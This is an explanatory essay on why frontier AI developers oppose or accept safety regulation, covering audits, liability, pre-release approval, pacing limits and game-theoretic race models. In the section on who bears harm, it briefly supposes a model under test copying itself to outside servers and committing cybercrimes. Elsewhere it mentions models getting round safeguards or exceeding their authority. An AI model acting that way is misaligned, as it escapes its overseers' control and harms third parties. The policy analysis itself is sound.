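# Why AI companies resist some safety rules, and how their agreement can be won

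## The companies, the policies and the people who must agree

A small number of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In late 2026 the best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek are some months behind. The heads of several of these companies say their products could do grave harm, because people might use them to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and the systems might act in ways that nobody can stop. A risk-reducing policy is any law, standard or joint practice meant to make such harm less likely. The companies have supported some of these policies, fought others, and asked for amendments to many more.

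AI companies' positions on safety rules change quickly. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's republication of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block the training or release of a model. The same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. No new law had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject.

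Companies that agree some rule is needed may still disagree about which one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of five developers. Anthropic wanted an agency with the power to forbid a release, while Meta rejected the idea of government review before release.

### Basic terms

Buy-in is a party's willingness to support a measure, or to comply with it, without a regulator having to force every step. Governments can compel companies, but they still need buy-in, mostly because companies know things that regulators don't. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They also assume that developers' incentives depart from the public interest,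 so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies comply.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A company that releases a model early keeps the revenue, while people who never bought the product bear much of the risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes certifying AI models roughly as aviation authorities certify aircraft, gives this mismatch between concentrated rewards and widely spread risks as one reason to regulate. AI companies also create externalities for each other. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

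A race rewards companies for being early, and taking care slows them down, so it can lower safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that this happens, but argues that competition can also raise standards when companies copy the responsible practices that help a rival attract good recruits and customers.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, applied the phrase to Amodei's plan because he thinks makers of small custom models cannot absorb its fixed costs as large laboratories can. His complaint more precisely describes a narrower tactic called raising rivals' costs, in which a company supports a rule because the rule burdens competitors more than itself. According to the Axios article on Ya Libnan, safety advocates reply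 that small models also pose dangers, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under floor preemption, the federal rule sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Whether they do matters in the United States because the states have legislated before the federal government.

### Who can grant or block what

Frontier developers hold the models, the staff and most of the information. They can admit or refuse outside examiners, and they can slow their own work without anyone's permission. There are few of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter that its drafters expected to cover 5 to 15 providers at any one time, though interface, a think tank, estimated that about 33 models exceeded the threshold that triggers the duties, 10^25 arithmetic operations in training.

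Investors decide whether a developer can move slowly, since they supply the capital and can withhold it. They may still have little control over a particular company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Outside shareholders would then have little power beyond selling their shares.

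Employees can refuse work, resign, or tell outsiders what they have seen. Job candidates also have some influence. Amodei writes that he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few such messages the other companies almost always take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects the messages are somewhat unreliable, because a candidate who wants to look like a good fit will praise whatever Anthropic is known for.

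Smaller AI firms can persuade legislators that a bill would crush competition and can undercut a company that has slowed down, but they cannot stop a frontier developer from training a model. Only legislators can bind every firm in their territory, including unwilling ones, and Congress can also override state laws. Regulators grant or refuse any permissions a law requires, write the detailed standards, and choose how strictly to enforce them.

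Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, can vouch for a company's claims or decline to. Their power stops about there. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools alongside, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports. They also work with instruments that age fast: AI systems are changing more quickly than the methods for evaluating them, writes Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

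Foreign governments can set conditions for access to their markets, as the European Union does. They can also make restraint elsewhere look pointless by letting their own developers continue. One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a full stop to development is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### What each policy costs a developer

Safety rules can take companies' money and time, expose their secrets and limit their freedom to act. The money is often the smallest burden. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft then under negotiation would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The exact figures deserve some caution because The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules and the draft dates from 2023. Even an accurate percentage would be little help in judging the harm from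 a lost month or a leaked secret. The order that follows runs roughly from least to most burdensome and would differ between companies.

The first policy is to publish a safety plan, which sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Most of these plans began as voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required the companies to keep. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such plans since January 2026. Publishing a plan takes staff time, reveals a little that the company might have kept secret, and gives critics a text to hold it to.

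Incident reports do more harm to a developer's reputation, because it must tell an authority, and perhaps the public, that something went wrong, possibly before it understands why. Anthropic has proposed a 15-day limit for reporting the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told California that they favoured wider reporting that would include cases where a model gets round its safeguards or exceeds its authority, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

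Protecting whistleblowers costs a company hardly any money, but the company loses control over which internal disagreements become public and can no longer punish the employee who discloses them. The lawyer Tam writes in *United States* that Connecticut has legislated on this point, and Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both favour an industry-wide duty.

Third-party audits, in which an organisation independent of the developer examines its safety practices, have substantial costs. According to Homewood and colleagues, senior managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews, lawyers supervise the disclosure of documents, and the reviewer's fee grows with the hours. The larger worry is that secrets will leak. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case,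 an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Homewood and colleagues favour outside reviews but concede that some of the costs stay the same however small the review. Small companies may therefore be unable to afford one, which gives Sacks's objection some force.

How much an audit restricts a company depends on what the auditor may examine. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its own safety plan, while an adequacy review checks whether that plan would keep the danger acceptably low, so a company with a weak plan could pass the first and fail the second. Google has proposed that auditors start with compliance. OpenAI favors annual compliance audits, with a separate technical assessment when serious risks appear. Anthropic wants a state-run fund to pay the assessors, so that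 no company pays its own examiner. Some proposals go further and call for embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff that is close to an employee's. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require them.

Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm its models do to others and leaves its engineers free to choose their own precautions. The company may owe nothing for years and then face a claim too large for anyone to have budgeted for. Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and that its insurance might not be enough, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

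When approval is required before release, a regulator decides whether a company can release its model. *Certified Safe* sets out a scheme in which a developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computing power must first get permission to train, and must supply a timetable and a forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A model that passes gets a document stating the conditions of its lawful use. The developer gives up secrecy from the first day and cannot be sure when, or whether, it will launch the model. Meta objects that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to a new body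 that industry would fund and government would supervise.

A power to halt models already in use would burden companies in similar ways, and the two companies that wrote to California in October differ on it. Anthropic would let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them. According to iXBT, OpenAI added that a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, once they run on other people's machines. A company that publishes its weights may therefore be unable to meet a shutdown duty in full.

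Limits on the pace of development are probably the most burdensome rules for AI companies, because the companies are racing one another. Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has proposed that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A company that trained a new frontier model every six months would then go without its best model for that work for a third to half of the time. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself as an experiment and has delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports.

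### Support, compliance, trust and consensus

People who say that companies "agree" to a safety rule may mean any of four things, including support and compliance. Support is a public position in favour of the rule, and compliance is doing what it requires. A company can oppose a rule and still have to comply with it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice and said that Europe was on the wrong path. The code was a voluntary guide to meeting a binding law, and *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* explains that a company that refuses to sign must still obey the law. A company can also support a rule before there is anything to comply with, as OpenAI does with the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed as of late November 2026.

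Rivals trust each other when each company expects the others to keep to a precaution even when nobody is looking. This trust matters because some developers define the risk they will accept partly by what competitors have already released. Homewood and colleagues make this point about Meta and OpenAI, and they suggest that published reviews could ease the pressure to rush. Without some such evidence, a company that suspects its rivals of carelessness has grounds in its own policy to relax its precautions.

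Companies can share a general view of what ought to happen and still disagree about the details. By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but split over the role of the federal government. Schuett and colleagues' distinction between principles and rules helps to explain this. A developer gives up very little by endorsing a principle such as "Frontier AI should be safe and secure", but a rule that names the test, the deadline and the person who can refuse approval imposes burdens that differ from firm to firm.

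No single kind of evidence can show why companies resist a rule or what brings them to accept it. Companies have a stake in what they say, even when they are sincere. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said he thought many of the companies' safety views were genuine, and also that cheaper rivals made these companies commercially vulnerable. Companies can also present the same fact differently to different audiences. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic first disclosed a delay in training among the risks in its prospectus and a month later presented one to the public as a safety measure. Mathematical models leave out public relations, but they reduce a company to a few numbers. Actual laws show how real companies respond, but laws differ in scope,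 penalties, timing and political sponsors all at once, so when a developer fights one bill and accepts the next, that alone doesn't show which difference changed its mind.

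## What economic theory predicts a company will oppose or support

Economists usually explain a company's position on a rule by comparing the rule's costs to the company with its benefits to the company. For AI safety rules, the costs often exceed the benefits. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company, and the company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Delay immediately reduces its revenue and weakens its market position, and investors put their money into companies that grow. If this is true, executives could believe every warning about AI and still fight a rule that would benefit the public.

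### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety rule would cost a company $600 million by delaying its next model, but would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The rule is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to society. But the company could lose at most $100 billion in the disaster, because that is all it owns, so the rule is worth only $100 million to the company. It objects because the rule would cost it more than that.

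If the same rule also binds every rival, customers can't switch to a competitor to avoid the delay, and the company's cost falls to $80 million. It still gets $100 million of protection, so it gains $20 million by supporting the rule.

The $520 million difference between the two cases is business that would have passed to rivals, so it is a loss to the company but not to society. A company that tells legislators the rule costs $600 million is therefore counting its rivals' gains as a national loss. The social cost of the delay is much smaller, and consists mainly of what customers lose by waiting or by using a worse product, plus the company's spending on compliance.

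Whether a company opposes a rule also depends on how large it thinks the danger is. If its executives believed that the rule cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the rule would be worth $10 million to them, and they would object even to the version that costs $80 million. A company can therefore oppose a rule because it honestly disagrees about the risk, as well as out of selfishness.

### Who bears the harm

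The example assumes that outsiders suffer most of the harm, which is true of only some AI accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt third parties. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, so companies will try to fix the problem even if no law requires them to. Trout argues that this unreliability has slowed the use of AI in core financial work, and that the company that fixes it would therefore gain a large advantage over its rivals.

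In his example of harm to third parties, a model being tested copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer was using the model, so none could have punished the company beforehand by choosing a safer product.

Companies' published research fits this distinction fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, which makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Another 24% dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Companies had a regulatory reason to study this, since many governments were considering rules that would require AI systems to explain their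 decisions. The review found no papers on dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, and none on containing a system that its own developer does not trust. It covered only published work, and the companies' priorities may have changed since 2024.

A disaster would still hurt the company that caused it, and its competitors too. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set off a public and regulatory backlash that damaged the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its expansion. Trout thinks AI developers face the same danger, and Anthropic has warned its shareholders of it. Every developer therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful. It has less reason to be careful itself, because it keeps all the money it saves by skimping on safety, while its rivals suffer much of the damage to the industry's reputation.

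### How much a company would have to pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it owns too little to compensate its victims in full. Because such a company stands to lose less than the full damages, it tends to take too little care. In earlier work, Trout argued that this was the main problem with AI developers' incentives, but he changed his mind after looking at their finances.

Trout asked whether each developer could pay damages of about $20 billion, which he takes to be roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each has revenue and net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have sold their shares instead. Trout's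 figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown several times larger since then, so a $20 billion bill is now less likely to bankrupt them.

The largest developers, then, seem able to pay for a $20 billion accident. The $1 trillion disaster in the worked example is fifty times larger, and would exceed even Alphabet's net assets. It would also use up nearly all the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers (roughly their assets minus what they owe), which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. Limited assets therefore matter a great deal for the worst disasters, but for the biggest companies they hardly matter in accidents that a court might plausibly deal with.

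A company's wealth matters only if a court makes it pay. Trout thinks developers would probably escape liability for many harms that arise when several AI systems interact, because victims would struggle to prove which system caused the harm. Governments may also absorb some of the cost. If officials regard a developer as vital to the economy or national security, they may send emergency services, pay relief to victims or offer the company favourable contracts, and a company that expects such help has less reason to take care.

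Insurance could partly fix this. An insurer can charge careless companies more, so that they pay every year for the risk of a remote disaster. It can also inspect a company's work or refuse to cover it. But insurers currently cover little of the catastrophic risk. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment on any single claim. Developers also have little reason to seek more coverage. A judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay, and overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance.

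Trout therefore wants the law to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. He works for a company that insures AI systems, although he says it did not fund the research. He also admits that insurance can make matters worse, because it weakens a company's own reasons for caution and some insurers have helped clients comply only on paper or hide damaging information.

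### What delay costs

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, because he thinks the race for market share affects their behaviour more. In mid-2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and Musk's company xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected an enormous market. A start-up that loses money every year and misses its growth targets can lose its backers and then have to close or sell itself. Its managers are likely to worry more about that than about a disaster that may never happen. When one company speeds up, its rivals also have a reason to move faster.

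Trout argues that companies neglect the rarest and worst risks. He cites press reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems. He also discusses a survey in which 70% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed said safety research should have higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence than the press reports because it recorded what researchers wanted, not what companies did.

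Competition can also make companies more careful. When customers can switch easily and see which product is safer, companies may win business by improving safety, and in some economic models they spend too much on it. The difficulty with AI is that a business can hardly check whether a developer has guarded against a catastrophe, though it can test a chatbot for errors before buying it.

Employees can push a company to support safety rules or to oppose them. Delaney and colleagues expect a company with a good reputation for safety to attract better staff, and California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so engineers there can leave for a rival they consider more responsible. But in the best-known threat of a mass departure from an AI company, in November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees demanded the return of Altman, whom the board had removed as chief executive.

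Investors' influence also varies. A start-up that must raise money again within a year has to care what investors think of a delay. Anthropic's founders can risk a delay more easily because they largely keep control whatever outside shareholders think.

### Why companies sometimes ask for regulation

In the worked example, a company has one innocent reason to ask for a rule. When the rule binds everyone, the company can take a precaution without losing customers over it. Economists have also offered less flattering explanations for such requests.

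In 1971 George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. Companies obtain regulation from government much as they would buy any other product, and they can use it to keep new competitors out. This idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

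A compact group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers, who are often poorly informed (ProMarket, 2021). The producers can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office. The handful of frontier AI developers and the general public fit this description closely. But Stigler wrote as if this pattern held nearly everywhere, and a retrospective in ProMarket puts that overclaiming first among five weaknesses in his article.

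The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in 1983 and called it "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned on moral grounds to ban Sunday liquor sales, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it sent Sunday drinkers to them. Politicians could justify voting for it with the Baptists' arguments while also gaining the bootleggers' support. In AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists, and any company that profits from a rule that burdens its rivals is a bootlegger, though one company could easily be both. Such unlikely alliances can form whether or not the rule is a good one.

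Large companies can profit from a rule most easily when complying has a fixed cost, which is the clearest case of raising rivals' costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety audit costs every developer $10 million. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, and one with $50 million would spend 20%. If the small developer leaves the market and the large one earns $40 million in profit from its customers, the large developer ends up $30 million better off, even if the audit prevents no harm.

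*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that large technology companies supply lawmakers with expertise and often promote standards that match what they already do, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply. Its main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry because they feared that voters would approve a privacy measure directly, and industry groups lobbied to shape the bill rather than block it. The state's assessment found that small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

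Dickinson, who opposes most laws written for a particular technology, concedes that the act gave users more rights and says that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. His case shows companies softening a law they had not asked for, but it does not show them seeking a law to shut out competitors.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) also worries about regulatory capture, but writes that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competition. He is more concerned about law, medicine, education and the media, which all stand to lose business to AI. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. If he is right, a developer could support strict safety tests and still have good reason to fear the agency that would run them.

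Large companies can also gain from a rule that is worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. Both sets of rules may do more good than harm. A critic who shows that an AI safety rule favours established companies has found a real drawback, but still has to show that it outweighs the protection.

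Supporters of AI safety laws reply that such laws can exempt small firms. A law can apply only to companies above a certain revenue or, like the European Union's strictest duties, only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. With a revenue threshold, the $50 million developer in the audit example would pay nothing.

Exemptions based on computing power may not last, though. Ball points out that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models and eventually reaches firms that cannot afford to comply. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. A revenue threshold should also protect small firms for longer, but it would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model.

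A company's reaction to exemptions can also help show why it supports a rule. If it wants the rule to drive out small competitors, it should oppose exempting them. If it mainly fears carelessness by other frontier developers, it should readily accept the exemption unless it also covers one of them.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The table shows whether the theory predicts that a company will oppose or support each main kind of safety rule. The predictions assume that companies care only about money, so if a company behaves differently, that is evidence that it also cares about something else.

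| Rule | Who should oppose it most | What should reduce the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Companies that do not already do so | Protection for trade secrets |
| Audits with high fixed costs | Smaller developers and their investors | Exemptions by revenue, or shared funding |
| Liability for catastrophes | Companies rich enough to pay | A cap on damages, or affordable insurance |
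| Approval before release | Companies that depend on frequent launches | A deadline for the regulator, and the same duty for rivals |
| Limits on the pace of development | Companies trying to catch up with the leader | Proof that the leader is slowing down too |

A company's opposition should weaken when a rule that covered it alone is extended to its rivals. Disputes over state laws are a useful test of whether competition explains a company's opposition. A state law can bind every developer that does business in the state, so competition among American companies cannot explain why one of them would fight a state bill and then accept the same text from Congress. The company might fear having to follow different rules in different states, or it might expect Congress to weaken the text. Foreign competition could explain opposition to both versions, since neither would bind foreign developers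 that sell nothing in the United States.

Governments could also offer companies something in return for accepting a rule. Under Ball's proposal, developers could choose to have their safety practices certified by a private body that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If cost is their real objection, many developers should sign up. But the threat of those lawsuits would no longer encourage developers to take care, so the certifiers would have to be strict enough to make up for it.

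Meta opposes government review before release, while Anthropic, which has far fewer assets, favours it. If limited assets were the main reason for opposition, we would expect the reverse, because the richest companies have the most to lose from a disaster. This supports Trout's view that judgment-proofness is not the main problem. Meta may expect the rule to cost it more, or Anthropic may already do much of what the rule would require. The two companies may also disagree about the danger.

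These explanations call for different remedies. If a company objects to the cost of a rule, lawmakers can win it over by changing the rule, for instance by extending it to rivals or setting the regulator a deadline. A company that thinks the danger is small may object even to a cheap rule until it sees evidence of the danger.

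## Mathematical models of races between developers

A developer's best choice about safety often depends on what its rivals choose. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Game theorists assign each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices, then work out what the players would do if each wanted its own highest payoff. Because they choose the payoffs, their models cannot measure how much pressure real AI companies are under. The models are more useful for working out when an agreement on safety would hold.

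### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, must each decide whether to develop an AI model carefully or in a hurry, without knowing what the other will do. This table shows invented payoffs, with firm A's first in each cell and firm B's second.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and only 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both firms hurry and get 1 each, although they would both prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve it, because A would get more by hurrying even if it were certain that B would be careful.

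Now suppose a disaster would hurt the hurried firm too, so that a firm that hurries while the other is careful gets 2 instead of 4. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A can expect 3p if it is careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it hurries. A therefore does better by being careful when 3p is more than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. The outcome now depends on trust, because each firm will be careful if it expects the other to be and hurry if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

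A penalty can solve the prisoner's dilemma even if the firms don't trust each other. If a regulator takes 2 from the payoff of any firm that hurries, hurrying brings 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a hurried one. Being careful brings 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases. Both firms are then careful, and each ends up 2 better off than before. A selfish firm could therefore sensibly ask for a penalty that applies to itself too. But the penalty only works if the regulator catches enough offenders. If it caught only half of them, the expected penalty would fall to 1, and a firm would do no better by being careful than by hurrying.

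Repeating the game can have a similar effect. Suppose the firms play the prisoner's dilemma many times, and each will always hurry once the other has done so. A firm that hurries gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it should stay careful if the chance of another round is always above one third. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) therefore think that single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is. They add that very rapid progress in AI could make the real race more like a single round, because a firm far enough ahead would have little to fear from retaliation.

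### Knowing who is ahead

The two-firm game leaves out skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes it in a model that many later researchers have built on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

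A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

The maximum capability determines how much cutting corners on safety can help a team win. Giving up all safety adds 1 point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, a strong team can often be safe and still win. If they range from 0 to 0.1, almost any team could win by being reckless.

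Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. In all three cases the information concerns who is ahead. The teams do not share safety methods or inspect each other's precautions. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

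| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it expects to lose otherwise. The winner is therefore reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is known, close races are dangerous, because the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

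When capabilities vary widely, close races are still fairly common, but it is rare for every team to be weak. Revealing who is ahead therefore raises the danger in the rows where capability ranges up to 2, but lowers it in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. With an enmity of 1, capabilities up to 2 and no information about any team's capability, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

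Real developers test their own models, so they cannot choose complete ignorance. In practice, they must choose between the last two columns, and which is better depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for developers to build the trust they would need to agree on safety.

### When luck helps decide the winner

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their players are two states racing for a military technology, and each again has a capability and chooses a level of safety. The probability that the first state wins is

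1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its capability minus its safety, less the same figure for its rival. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When m is 50, the same lead wins more than 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting safety then improves a state's chance of winning only slightly. Luck also affects whether making capabilities public is safer than keeping them secret. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, making them public increased the danger when m was above 6 and reduced it when m was below 6, where a lower m means more luck. Public information discourages states that are far behind from taking desperate risks, but it encourages states that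 are close together to cut safety. Cutting safety is tempting only when small leads matter, so with enough luck the benefit of openness is larger than the harm.

As in the earlier model, the states learn only who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and found that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, however, intensified a race by showing the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa, which kept its nuclear weapons secret, did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases make the argument plausible, but they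 are weak tests of it because the countries differed in many ways besides what they knew.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most in new fields and least near the end of a race, when researchers know what remains to be done. Openness about capabilities could therefore help early on and be dangerous later. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the risk, because developers who believe it expect a small lead to be decisive.

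In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This version probably fits AI better, since several developers test and release powerful models. Each state takes less care in this version, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. A careless rival also makes a careful state less careful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy chose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

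### When developers can respond to each other

In the models so far, each player makes one decision and then waits for the result. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race in which states can use a risky technology immediately or first learn how to make it safer. The states always know each other's capabilities. If they are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap makes the race safer between mild rivals but more dangerous between bitter ones. A policy that extends the leader's advantage could therefore backfire if the rivals are hostile enough.

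*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model in which the leading state can share technical discoveries if the lagging state promises not to pursue one kind of technology. Both states may keep this bargain without outside enforcement, because each would lose something by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the states is neither too wide nor too narrow. The lagging state gains useful knowledge from this sharing, whereas it would learn only its position from a ranking.

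Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, as Amodei has proposed they should. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model leaves out harm to anyone else, so firms that cared about the public would find it easier to slow down than the firms in the model do.

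Suppose, as an invented example, that two firms' profits would each grow by 10% a year if both raced at full speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. Slowing to match safety would lower each firm's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If racing exposed them to a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both would be better off slowing down together than racing together. They might still race, because each could gain even more by racing while the other slowed down.

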